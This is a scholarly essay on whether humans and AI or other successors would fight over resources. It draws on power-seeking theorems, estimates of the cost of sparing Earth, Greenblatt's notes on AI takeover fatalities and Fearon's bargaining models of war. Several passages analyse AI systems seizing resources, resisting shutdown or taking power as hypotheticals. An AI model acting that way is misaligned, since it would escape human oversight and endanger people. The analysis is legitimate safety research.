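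These theorems show only that the agent takes something. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy example, the Bit Universe, to show how much it might take. Every region is a row of cells, each containing a 0, a 1 or an X, which marks a cell the agent has burnt. Burning a cell yields one unit of energy, and turning a 0 into a 1 uses one unit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If it is indifferent to region h, and the other regions start with at least as many 0s as h has cells, every optimal plan burns all of h or all but one cell. If the agent left two cells in h, it could burn one and use the energy to turn a 0 into a 1 elsewhere. If no 0s were left to change, it must have burnt cells elsewhere that it could have spared by burning h instead.

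The inhabitants fare little better if the agent does care about h, because it then turns some of the cells into 1s and burns the rest, leaving at most one 0. Inhabitants who liked a particular pattern of 0s and 1s lose it either way. An indifferent agent treats the region as a rival good, like the sandwich, while an agent with its own plans for the region is in a dispute with the inhabitants over a shared good, like the television.

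Nobody in region h fights back, though. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that their model can include other agents only if the main agent has some general way to predict the results of its actions in the regions where those agents live. They also assume that the main agent maximises its score perfectly and stands outside the world it acts on. Resistance is probably the most serious omission for a forecast of war, because a cheap lunch involves no permanent losses and wars nearly always do. The theorems therefore cover taking resources that nobody can defend. If humans could permanently destroy some of the attacker's machines, the theorems would not apply, even if the attacker would gain more from victory than it lost.

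The two researchers expect the agent to trade with humans for as long as trade brings it more resources than force would. They think we can reasonably assume trade has this advantage only if the agent is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

### What happens to the sandwiches

In Spolaore and Wacziarg's model, tastes affect the risk of war over a rival good only when the cost of war to each side is between R(1 − d)/2 and R/2. Here R is the good's value to a side that likes it, and d is the fraction by which its value is lower for a side that does not. The d of 0.6 in the earlier example might suit a good whose value depends heavily on taste, such as a ham sandwich. But a megawatt of electricity is worth about as much to a mind that composes music as to one that plays chess, so its d is close to zero and the range is very narrow.

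If d is zero, the band closes at R/2. With a prize worth 100, everyone is then willing to fight when the cost is below 50 and nobody is when it is above 50, whatever their final goals are. At the earlier cost of 25, the probability of war rises from 0.34 for sibling populations and 0.25 for unrelated ones to 1 for both, provided that the two sides are equally strong and cannot bargain. The thesis still matters if it is only approximately true, because the width of the band is Rd/2, which falls from 30 when d is 0.6 to 5 when d is 0.1.

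Needing the same resources does not settle disputes over shared goods, such as laws. Two populations that find electricity equally useful can still disagree about whether each copy of a person should have a vote. If nearly all rival goods were like electricity, value difference would no longer lower the risk of conflict over resources, but it would still raise the risk of conflict over laws. In the earlier calculation, value difference lowered the overall risk of war as long as fewer than a third of disputes concerned shared goods, but in this case that threshold would fall to zero.

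Chu's argument would still hold for rival goods whose value depends on taste, such as sea views, holy places and perhaps farmland. It is weakest for the goods that software-based successors would need most.

### Theorems about power

The best-known formal result comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to collect rewards. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, examines which actions are best under most possible rewards. Its argument relies on counting cases. Suppose an agent can end up in one of three states, one of which is being switched off, and three different rewards are assigned to the states in every possible way. In two thirds of the assignments, the best state is one that the agent can reach only by staying on. With ten states and ten different rewards, the proportion is nine tenths.

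The philosopher Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that this result assumes an agent that moves forever through a finite set of states and tries to maximise the sum of the rewards attached to them, with later rewards counting for less. Many goals don't have this form. He makes a similar complaint about Benson-Tilsen and Soares, whose results depend on particular rules for how regions and resources change. By Tarsney's account, the philosopher David Thorstad went further in 2024, arguing that these theorems do not show what they purport to show and do not strongly support worries about catastrophe. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, raised a more basic problem. Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and Sharadin finds the existing accounts inadequate for it.

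Shuffling the rewards also treats every arrangement as equally likely, but nobody chooses an AI system's goals that way, and certainly not a child's. A proof about most possible minds is therefore weak evidence about the minds people would make, unless the makers have very little control over the result.

Tarsney tried to defend what is right in the thesis with fewer assumptions. In his model, an agent faces a tree of choices and chance events. Its goal is drawn at random from a distribution that favours no outcome over another and excludes only complete indifference. He defines power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that the agent can bring about. If one position offers everything that another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first extends the range in every direction, the agent is certain to choose it, and would even accept a small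 enough risk of a bad outcome to get it. Extra money, energy or computing power comes close to this, though Tarsney admits that it takes quite a bit of idealisation to suppose that they help with every possible end.

Starting a war fits neither description. An attacker gains some possibilities and gives up others, such as a future with its cities intact and its trading partners alive. Tarsney proves that no convergent goal can rank all the options an agent might face, and he says most real choices involve such trade-offs. He thinks the thesis is a better guide to agents that have a good chance at absolute or near-absolute power. Like the region model, his results are therefore more useful for predicting what a dominant population would do to a helpless one than for predicting war between near equals.

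### Useful to have, but not worth pursuing

Gallow is more sceptical in *Instrumental Divergence*. He argues that Bostrom conflates what would be useful to have with what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help Gallow, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, a stockpile of weapons might be useful to successors without being worth the effort of acquiring it.

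He then imagines a superintelligent agent with random desires and asks which acts those desires would favour. In a single choice between two acts, such as seizing a power station or leaving it alone, they are equally likely to favour either. Gallow does find some biases in more complicated decisions. The agent is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or give it more choices later. These biases can conflict when the agent considers plans to seek power. In an online comment on a draft of his paper, Gallow wrote that an agent is somewhat more likely to follow such a plan because there are more plans of that kind, and somewhat less likely because their results are harder to predict. He had no idea which effect would be larger.

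The even odds arise because Gallow draws the desires at random, favouring no outcome over any other, and looks at a single choice with no later ones to prepare for. In the region model, the agent can go on to use the resources it takes. For most of his analysis, Gallow also lets the agent care about its actions as well as their results, so one mind might want electricity but dislike seizing it, while another might enjoy the seizure. In the region model, only the final states count, so the agent cannot object to a method. It is unclear which assumption fits successors better. Enhanced people and emulations would start out with human scruples about how they get things, whereas an AI system might have been trained only on results.

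Gallow's argument weakens the claim he set out to test, that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence. It doesn't help Chu's case, because an agent with random desires would be just as likely to attack as to keep the peace, and the owners of the power station would still have reason to worry.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute a different item on Bostrom's list, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, successors' goals may drift more than Bostrom expects, which would make long-range forecasts of those goals less reliable. But energy would still be useful for whatever goals successors had at the time.

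### Goals that make resources worth fighting for

A goal is satiable if a limited amount of resources is enough to achieve it, and open-ended if more resources always help. The case for convergence is much stronger for open-ended goals. Gallow describes an agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to hoard resources or develop new technology, because that would delay the milk.

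Bostrom thinks an agent with a modest goal might still keep acquiring resources. One that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips could go on acquiring them after it had made the paperclips, in order to check repeatedly that there were 32. But it would do so only if it had nothing better to do and could get the resources without giving anything up. Suppose it is already 99.9999 percent sure that it has succeeded. Further checks can add at most one in a million to its chance of success, so fighting a war for the resources would not be worth even a one in a thousand chance of destroying the paperclips. An agent that has nearly achieved a satiable goal may take resources that are freely available, but it has little reason to fight. If it is still far from achieving the goal, it may fight as hard as any other agent.

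A population's demand for resources can also grow without limit even when each member is easily satisfied. For example, an emulation might be content with a single server, but if emulations copy themselves whenever a server becomes available, they will fill every server there is.

The thesis also requires goals that extend into the future. Bostrom says this explicitly about self-preservation, and it applies to conquest too, because a war's losses come before its gains. Suppose two sides fight over a prize worth 100, which the winner receives after ten years, and each side loses 25 immediately. A population that gives each year 90 percent of the weight of the year before would value the prize at about 35 today. An even chance of winning it would be worth about 17, less than the 25 lost by fighting, so this population would prefer peace, while a sufficiently patient one would fight.

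Finally, the thesis depends on agents having little regard for others. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to states, which can want power without wanting to obliterate every competitor, perhaps because they give at least a little weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. The third theorem of Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggests that this concern must outweigh whatever the agent could gain by taking the resources, so a slight concern for humans protects them only when the agent would give up little by sparing them. The agent must also care about what humans themselves want, or it may rearrange their region for what it considers their own good.

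### The wish to dominate

In a 2019 essay for Scientific American, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. Humans evolved that wish because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. AI systems did not evolve, so Zador and LeCun think these systems will not have it unless somebody builds it in.

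Bostrom accepts most of the premise. He warns against reading human passions into artificial minds, and imagines one whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on a beach. He dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. He notes that people have no drive to file their tax returns, but file them to avoid trouble that would interfere with other things they want. A successor population could likewise take land because it served their other goals, without feeling any urge to take it. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, says his nine-year-old nephew easily understands why a chess robot would resist being turned off. The explanation doesn't involve malice towards the person trying to turn it off.

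*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, makes the better objection that a program's goal has no meaning outside the space the program searches. An ordinary chess program can't try to avoid being unplugged, because no position on its board represents the plug. This is right about chess programs, but successors who lived alongside humans would need to make plans about the physical world, including the power supply.

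Zador and LeCun's point still matters for the risk of war, because humans have fought over rank, revenge and glory as well as land, and minds without those motives would have fewer reasons to attack. They would also stop when fighting no longer benefited them. If a population wanted human land only because it was useful, humans could hope to deter it or offer it something else instead. That is harder with a population that enjoys ruling.

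The reassurance that successors may not wish to dominate applies only to minds that evolution did not shape. Enhanced people would inherit whatever wish humans have to dominate others, and emulations would start out with it too. AI systems might acquire a similar wish if they copied themselves and competed for hardware, because the systems that seized the most hardware would leave the most copies. In that case, even if the first AI systems had no wish to dominate, that would be poor evidence about later ones.

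## Whether abundance or distance removes the competition

Chu's second argument is that even if successors need energy and materials as much as humans do, the two populations might not fight over them if there is plenty for everyone. He thinks technology keeps enlarging the stock of usable resources, and points out that humanity's yearly energy use equals about one hour of the sunlight that reaches the upper atmosphere. Successors would enlarge the stock faster than humans can. They could also design themselves to live in deserts, oceans and outer space, and leave humans the places where humans can live.

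Many Neolithic villages seem to have had no defences, which suggests to Chu that early farmers relieved tensions by moving to new land. He also thinks conquest is a sign of weakness. The Spanish empire plundered because its domestic economy was weak, whereas rich countries today don't need to seize land to grow. But he adds that once a frontier closed, war became a chief means of keeping population in line with resources. On his account, open land kept the peace only until farmers had filled it, so his argument depends on how long successors would take to fill the space available to them.

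### How long the sunlight would last

Chu's figure is about right. Earth intercepts roughly 174,000 terawatts of sunlight and humanity uses about 20, so the supply is nearly 9,000 times present use. (An hour is one part in 8,766 of a year, which gives the same answer.) If energy use grows by a fraction g every year, it equals the whole supply after

t = ln(8,766) / ln(1 + g)

years. The Sun's total output is about 2.2 billion times what reaches Earth, and the same formula shows how long that would last.

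| Yearly growth in energy use | Years until use equals all sunlight reaching Earth | Years from using 1 percent of that sunlight to using all of it | Years until use equals the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 399 | 203 | 1,345 |
| 10% | 95 | 48 | 321 |
| 30% | 35 | 18 | 117 |

Growth of 2.3 percent a year multiplies energy use by about ten each century. Errors in the starting figures make little difference to the dates. If successors could capture only a tenth of the sunlight, the dates in the second column would arrive roughly 101, 24 and 9 years sooner.

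Humans would be in trouble before their successors used all of Earth's sunlight, because the same light grows crops and warms the planet. People might also get little warning. At 30 percent annual growth, a population that uses 1 percent of Earth's sunlight, and seems not to need farmland, would need all of the sunlight within 18 years.

Chu could reply that nobody has to grow at these rates. Human families have become smaller as countries became richer, and successors might likewise stop growing at a comfortable size. But all of them would have to stop to prevent a shortage. If one successor in every thousand belongs to a group that grows by 30 percent a year, and the rest are content with what they have, the majority's restraint delays the shortage by only about 26 years, unless the majority also restrains the growing group.

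Moving into space postpones the shortage but does not prevent it if demand keeps growing. If successors spread in every direction at the speed of light, the volume they reached would increase with the cube of time. After t years it could grow by at most about 3/t a year, which is 3 percent after a century and 0.3 percent after a thousand years. Demand growing at a steady 2.3 percent a year would therefore eventually exceed the resources within reach.

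Abundance is a good reason to expect no fighting over resources for a few centuries if successors grow as slowly as human economies do, but only for a few decades if they multiply as quickly as software can be copied.

### Having room elsewhere

Like Chu, Bardi starts from Gause's law in *The Limits to AIs* and reaches a similar conclusion. He accepts that humans and AI systems are competing for land, but expects the competition to pass because AI systems will find much better sources of energy in space. He thinks they may leave most of the Earth to humans, and compares the eventual boundary to the treeline between forest and grass.

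A better habitat elsewhere isn't always a reason to give up the old one. Humans have plenty of room and still destroy the habitat of chimpanzees, as *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* points out. This page is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. People can use the chimpanzees' land as well as the land they already have. An AI system could likewise use the resources of both Earth and space.

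The timing is also a problem for Bardi and Chu. Space can relieve the competition only once successors can live and build there. Until then, a population that left humans half of the Earth would be giving up half of everything within its reach. Competition would therefore be worst early on, when the two sides are also most likely to be close enough in strength to fight.

### What it would cost to spare the Earth

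Once successors could use the whole Sun, leaving the Earth alone would cost them very little. Earth's share of the sunlight is the area of its disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as its orbit. With a radius r of 6.4 million metres and a distance D of 150 billion metres from the Sun, that is

πr² / 4πD² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or slightly less than half a billionth. Optimists infer that a spacefaring population would not bother to take it.

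Yudkowsky replied to them in a 2024 post. He imagines a superintelligence that builds a Dyson shell, a layer of solar collectors around the Sun. To let light reach Earth, it would have to leave a hole in the shell and give up about half a billionth of the Sun's energy. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is about $77. Arnault can afford to give a stranger $77, but he won't do it unless he wants to. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would likewise need a reason to give up even that little sunlight.

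Successors could also kill humans without attacking them. Soares notes in *But why would the AI kill us?* that if an AI system built a structure enclosing the Sun, life on Earth would freeze. Humans would presumably resist the construction if they could.

Yudkowsky's argument is valid for the agent he describes, which has no interest in humans at all. The size of the solar system would not be enough to protect humans from such an agent. But an agent would give up so little by sparing Earth that even a very weak reason to do so would be enough, and his critics think such reasons are likely.

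### Slight regard

In a comment on Soares's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano guesses that killing humans would gain an AI system between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year. Christiano thinks most human societies would give up far more than that to preserve the environment, to avoid killing people they mostly don't care about, or to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Even a trace of such concerns in an AI system would outweigh what it could gain. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post notes that Arnault has given about 0.1 percent of his wealth to charity. Yudkowsky answers that Arnault gives for his own purposes, which need not include helping you.

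Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, argues that an AI system with very little regard for humans might keep them alive because doing so would use so few of its resources. Greenblatt thinks the AI system would mainly have to delay its expansion, since an AI economy that grew at full speed might boil the oceans. He expects the delay to be less than a month, and very probably less than a year, which would lose well under a billionth of the resources that AI systems could eventually reach. Keeping humans only as emulations might use a trillionth. Such a system might keep humans in shelters, or as software, and still ruin the Earth.

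Greenblatt's estimate of the loss from waiting assumes a patient successor. A successor that discounts the future by 1 percent a year would lose about one part in 1,200 of the value it expects by waiting a month, nearly a million times that estimate. Caring slightly about humans would not be enough to make it wait. Greenblatt adds that impatient AI systems would have less reason to seize power and more reason to accept a deal.

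A race between successors could make them sacrifice much more by sparing humans. If several AI systems are competing for the same territory, one that slows down for the sake of humans may lose its share to the others. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. The abundance Chu describes would not help, because the rivals are short of time. A forecaster should therefore ask whether the successors could restrain one another, as well as whether they would feel any kindness toward humans.

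Estimates of how likely AI systems are to care even slightly about humans vary widely. Assuming misaligned AI systems have already taken power, Greenblatt estimates an 85 percent chance that they have at least some small motive to keep humans alive, and a 20 percent chance that such a motive is not enough. He arrives at a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity. A reader who accepted the structure of his argument put the chance that AI systems would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call it overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone. These are all guesses, and Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort.

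Much of the disagreement is about what successors would care about if they cared only slightly. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI system would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation of them instead of keeping the originals. In *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?*, a discussion thread from 2024, one participant objects that even kindness copied from humans could be anything from the Buddha's to Stalin's. Both objections are much weaker for enhanced people and early emulations, who would have parents, friends and former neighbours among original humans, and could give their relatives half a billionth of the Sun's output as a trivial gift.

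### Trade, and the price of taking

Humans might also try to pay for their sunlight, but Yudkowsky doubts that they could. He accepts the law of comparative advantage, under which two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. But the law assumes that both countries continue to exist. It does not imply that humans could turn $77 worth of sunlight into something successors value more than what the successors could make with it.

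Greenblatt suggests that other powerful beings who care about humans, such as aliens the AI systems meet later, might compensate the systems for keeping humans alive, though this assumes a lot about the aliens.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Matthew Barnett makes a different argument, which seems to me stronger. The United States could easily occupy Costa Rica, but it doesn't, because it would presumably lose a little by doing so and gain even less. Likewise, even a small loss would be enough reason for successors not to take the Earth, as long as it exceeded what the Earth is worth to them. If humans could do $78 worth of damage while Arnault was taking his $77, he would do better to leave them alone.

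Abundance therefore helps to prevent war by making the Earth a less valuable prize. In Spolaore and Wacziarg's model, a side fights only if it expects to gain more from war than it would lose, and the richer successors become, the less the Earth adds to what they have. This protects humans for as long as they can still do noticeable damage. Commenters who side with Yudkowsky reply that a superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology could kill everyone while losing practically nothing. If they are right, Barnett's argument fails and humans' safety depends entirely on whether their successors care about them.

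Jessica Taylor's *On Eating the Sun* (2025) suggests that successors might compete with humans for the Sun itself, not just for Earth's share of the sunlight. The Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and the physical limit on how much a computer can calculate rises with its mass. Successors who wanted computers might therefore prefer to take the Sun apart, since leaving it whole for Earth's sake would mean giving up nearly all the mass nearby. They could then replace Earth's present sunlight with a fusion lamp, which would need only about four trillionths of the Sun's mass as fuel to run for a billion years. Keeping humans alive would take few resources, but it would require a deliberate effort, and humans would depend on whoever ran the lamp.

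### Separation in space

Chu expects distance to reduce tension, if not eliminate it. The philosopher Phil Torres (now Émile Torres) expects the opposite, and concludes in *Why we should think twice about colonizing space* (2018) that spreading through the universe could make the annihilation of humanity more likely. The political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose work inspired Torres, argued in the book *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion into space would add to the dangers humanity faces.

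Torres begins by comparing planets to islands, where newly arrived species evolve to suit local conditions. Settlers on Mars and on planets of other stars would become separate species, each with its own politics and religion. Natural selection would take a very long time to do this, but settlers who could redesign their children or their software might do it in a few generations. *Transhumanism and Adaptive Radiation* (Nielsen 2015) had already made a similar forecast, without Torres's gloomy conclusion.

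The argument then draws on Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who held that people live in a state of war unless they all fear a common power. No government could police populations scattered over such distances. These populations would have little in common and good reason to fear one another's weapons, so each might consider striking first. In *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, the philosopher John Danaher quotes Torres's conclusion that every second humanity delays colonization is immensely desirable.

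The astronomer Milan Ćirković rejects nearly all of this in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019). He argues that aggression and territoriality are products of natural selection, and that minds that no longer evolve biologically would leave them behind. But he also predicts that beings who want to build spaceships would defeat and outbreed beings who want to make paperclips, which weakens his argument because this is also a form of selection, and it favours expansion.

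Torres treats all space settlement alike, while Ćirković sorts it by how long messages take. Within the solar system the delay is minutes or hours, which he considers trivial. Between neighbouring stars it is years or decades, comparable to the delays in ancient empires. He accepts that some of the consequences Torres predicts might follow, but only across the galaxy, where messages take thousands of years. The comparison with ancient empires is incomplete, though, because they had to move soldiers as well as messages, and they did lose distant provinces. Early colonies, at least, would be in no position to fight. SelfAwarePatterns' *The real issues with colonizing space* (2019) notes that they would depend on Earth for many vital supplies.

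Torres mentions weapons that could destroy entire galaxies. Ćirković calculates that pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take all the energy in more than 3,000 suns and tens of millions of years. He is surely right to dismiss this, but people on two planets who feared each other could do devastating harm with much less energy. A one-tonne object moving at half the speed of light carries as much energy as 3,300 megatons of TNT, more than sixty times the yield of the largest bomb ever tested. Any ship that can reach another star within a few decades could therefore be used as a weapon. Within the solar system, Deudney worries about asteroids, because anyone who can steer one away from Earth can also steer one towards it.

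**The advantage of attack.** Ćirković thinks defenders of a planetary system would have an advantage of orders of magnitude over invaders. They could concentrate their forces, see the invaders coming, and destroy whatever the invaders had come for. Even if 99 percent of the galaxy's stars were colonized, billions of undefended ones would remain, so plunder would make no sense. This is a good argument against predictions of interstellar wars of conquest. But the wars Torres describes start from fear, and a population that only wants to remove a threat doesn't have to occupy or keep anything. The advantage of attacking then depends on whether one blow could prevent retaliation and how much warning the victim gets. If the attacker is ten light-years away and its missile travels at half the speed of light, the light from the launch arrives ten years before the missile does. At 99 percent of the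 speed of light, the warning shrinks to about 37 days.

Ćirković's case is therefore strongest between the stars and weakest within the solar system, where original humans and their successors would live first. Fleets could arrive there within months or years, and there is only one sun. Short delays make common government easier, as he says, but they also make it easier for each side to attack the other.

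His best point is that divergence does not require space travel. Enhancement and uploading could make minds just as different on Earth, where they would be much closer to their enemies. If successors will diverge anyway, it is hard to see why they would be safer in the same city. Separation would also remove many disputes over shared goods, because each settlement could have its own laws, but it would not settle disputes over what should be allowed anywhere. Torres fears that someone in a colonized universe would simulate billions of minds in agony, and anyone who could not tolerate that would object however far away it happened.

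Distance would also protect the two populations unequally. Successors spread over thousands of habitats could survive the loss of any one and strike back. Original humans who stayed on Earth would all be in a single, known location.

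## Whether the two sides can bargain instead of fighting

If humans and their successors want the same scarce thing and neither can get enough of it elsewhere, both could usually do better by agreeing on a division than by fighting, because fighting destroys part of what they want. Opposed interests are therefore not enough to explain a war, since people with opposed interests make deals all the time. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that an explanation of war between rational opponents must identify what prevented them from reaching an agreement beforehand.

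In the model, A and B contest a pot worth 1, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, the winner takes the whole pot, less a fraction d that the war destroys. If A wins with probability p, war is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. Both sides therefore prefer peace when A's share is between

p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

The bargaining range is the set of divisions that both sides prefer to war. If A's chance of winning is 0.5 and war destroys a fifth of the pot, both sides prefer any share for A between 0.4 and 0.6. If A's chance is 0.3, the range runs from 0.24 to 0.44. The range moves with the balance of power, but its width is always d, the fraction of the pot that war destroys, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

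Fearon assumes that fighting harms both sides, that the stakes are divisible, and that neither side likes gambling on its own survival. He measures the harm relative to the stakes, so it counts as large when two states have little to gain from beating each other, even if a war would do little damage. The model shows only that a peaceful division exists, and that division may be very unfair. For example, a population with a one in ten chance of winning would accept 8% of the stakes rather than fight.

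### How different values change the range

In Fearon's model, two states want more of the same thing. He does not work out what happens when their values differ, but simple arithmetic can extend the model to that case. Suppose two equally strong sides are dividing two goods, farmland and computing hardware. If both sides value the goods equally, an even split gives each side 0.5, while war gives each 0.4.

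Now suppose humans place 0.8 of the pot's value on the farmland and successors place 0.8 of it on the hardware. If each side takes the good it prefers, each gets 0.8, while war is still worth only 0.4, so the gain from peace quadruples. Neither side would gain by fighting even if one were much stronger, since a side certain of victory would still get no more than 0.8 from a war. This is a better argument for Chu's conclusion than Gause's law, because it doesn't depend on a claim about ecological niches.

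But the stronger side might not settle for the swap and could threaten war to get the farmland too. A weak population would have to give up most of it. The swap also depends on the two sides valuing the goods differently. If both need hardware and energy to about the same extent, as the instrumental convergence thesis suggests, they are back to splitting a single good.

Values that concern how the whole world goes have the opposite effect. Suppose each side loses k for every unit of the pot that the other side holds, because it dislikes what the other will do with it. An even split is then worth 0.5 − 0.5k to each side and war is worth 0.4 − 0.4k. Peace is better by

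0.1(1 − k),

which is 0.1 when k is 0, 0.05 when k is 0.5, and nothing when k is 1. The bargaining range shrinks even faster. Its width is d(1 − k)/(1 + k), which falls from 0.2 to about 0.07 as k rises from 0 to 0.5. If k is greater than 1, each side would give up a unit of its own to deprive the other of one, and no division beats war for both. If each side instead gained half a unit from every unit the other held, an even split would beat war by 0.15.

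Successors who abhorred livestock farming would have a positive k for any farmland humans owned. But their objection would be to the livestock, not to humans owning land, so humans could offer to grow crops instead in exchange for something else. Such a deal would lower k. For k to stay close to 1, one side would need to hate the other or object to nearly everything it does.

### Misjudged strength

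In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) applies Fearon's model to humans and AI and concludes that there is a significant chance of war. He considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can substitute for human labour across a wide range of the economy. He assumes that these systems have goals that conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and are roughly as powerful as humans. They would not need a state of their own, because they could fight a civil war or a guerrilla war inside human countries. He leaves out AI systems dramatically stronger than humans because they would lose almost nothing in a war, and he compares their position to that of people who step on anthills.

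One of his worries is that the two sides would disagree about who would win. If war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over, each side will insist on a share of at least 0.8 times its estimated chance of winning. No division can satisfy both if their estimates add up to more than 125 percent. They could still settle if each put its chances at 60 percent, but not if each put them at 65 percent.

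Goldstein expects large errors in estimates of who would win. Scores on AI tests do not translate into chances of winning a war, and AI systems can behave in surprising ways in new settings. There would be no earlier wars between humans and AI to learn from, and biological weapons might not affect machines. He also expects many humans to assume that AI will always be docile, and so to put their own chance of victory at 100 percent. They would then demand at least 80 percent of the pot, which the AI systems would accept only if they put their own chance at 25 percent or less.

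Fearon would consider this explanation incomplete, because two rational opponents who shared what they knew should reach the same estimate. He argues that sharing can be too dangerous. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan knew that its army was better than Russia believed. Russia would have dismissed a boast, and explaining how it planned to win would have made it harder for Japan to do so. An AI system that had found a way to shut down the power grid would face the same problem, since humans would fix the weakness as soon as they heard about it.

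Goldstein adds that humans and AI might draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Fearon treats this as a limit on rationality and leaves it out of his theory, but concedes that such limits may cause more disagreements about relative strength than secrets do.

Uncertainty about what successors want is less of an obstacle to bargaining than uncertainty about what they can do. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström 2024), a survey of the economics literature, explains that if both sides know the balance of power, a mediator can propose dividing what is in dispute in proportion to strength. A side with a 30 percent chance of winning would be offered 30 percent. War would give it the same share on average, minus its losses from fighting, so it accepts the offer however large or small those losses are. But if strength is hidden, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. A strong side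 must get a larger share, which gives a weak side a reason to pretend to be strong, and the only way to discourage this is to attach a risk of war to larger demands.

The reassuring half of this result assumes that each side wants the pot for itself and loses something by fighting, which rules out a very high k. It also depends on how the sides bargain. If one side can make a take-it-or-leave-it demand, it may gamble that the other will accept rather than fight.

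Learning what an opponent wants can also reveal that no acceptable deal exists. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell points out that becoming more certain about Hitler's aims in 1939 made Britain more willing to fight. In the usual models of misjudgement, by contrast, Britain would have preferred any concession to war once it knew what Hitler would accept.

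Even serious uncertainty does not always lead to war. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon by the political scientist Erik Gartzke, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads. Goldstein's reasons for misjudgement are therefore evidence that war would be more likely than usual, but they don't show how much more likely.

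### Power shifts

A commitment problem can cause war even when each side knows exactly how strong the other is and what the other wants. The most important case for successors is a power shift. Humans might be stronger today but expect to be much weaker soon, and successors could not credibly promise to respect today's bargain once they became the stronger side.

Suppose the pot renews every year, and both sides value each year's pot at 90 percent of the previous year's. All the years together are then worth ten times this year's pot. In a war, each side would lose the equivalent of one year's pot. Successors would have a 30 percent chance of winning a war this year and an 80 percent chance from next year on. In Fearon's model, the rising side makes a demand each year, and the other side either accepts it or fights.

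From next year, successors will be able to demand 90 percent of the pot, because humans would lose even more by fighting. To compensate humans, successors can offer at most all of this year's pot. Peace is then worth at most 1.9 to humans, while fighting now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6, so humans attack. If humans could keep 65 percent of the pot forever, they would get 6.5 and successors would get 3.5, compared with the 2 successors can expect from war. Both sides would prefer this deal to war, but humans know that successors would have a reason to break it next year.

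Fearon's general condition for such a preventive war is

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, δ is the weight of next year relative to this year, and c is what war costs the declining side. With the numbers above, humans fight if p₂ is more than about 0.34. A single year of concessions can make up for only a small permanent loss of power. But if the rise from 30 to 80 percent took eight years or more, the two sides could avoid war by making a new bargain each year. At the fastest peaceful pace, successors would have to leave humans nearly the whole pot until the shift was complete.

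The speed of the shift is therefore crucial, and Goldstein expects AI to gain power quickly. AI systems improve predictably with more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems can help build more capable ones. Enhanced people would probably gain power much more slowly, since each generation has to grow up.

In this example, humans are the declining side. In Fearon's words, that side "fears the peace it will have to accept" later, not a future attack. The prospect of peaceful displacement can therefore be a motive for starting a war. Someone who forecasts that successors will take over without violence has to explain why humans who believed the forecast would not fight while they still could.

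A side may refuse a bargain because it would make the other side stronger. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Goldstein thinks that AI systems would want the right to improve themselves and that humans would want to be able to switch them off. Any compromise on either point would affect who would win a war. Trading farmland for hardware has the same problem. Humans may have to refuse the trade even if it suits both sides' tastes, because successors with all the hardware would have the means of future military strength.

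Baliga and Sjöström call this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave him alone. They note that the two sides may avoid it through a series of short-term deals, if power grows smoothly with wealth and the side being paid can keep at least short-term promises.

**First strikes.** Powell shows that a large, rapid shift in power also explains wars that start because attacking first is an advantage, since the attacker shifts the balance of power in its own favour. In Fearon's model, no peaceful division is safe if attacking first, rather than being attacked, raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined cost of war. The same is true in Spolaore and Wacziarg's game with a divisible prize. Fearon doubts that leaders often face an advantage this large, or that they did even in 1914, and thinks that first-strike advantages matter mostly because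 they narrow the bargaining range.

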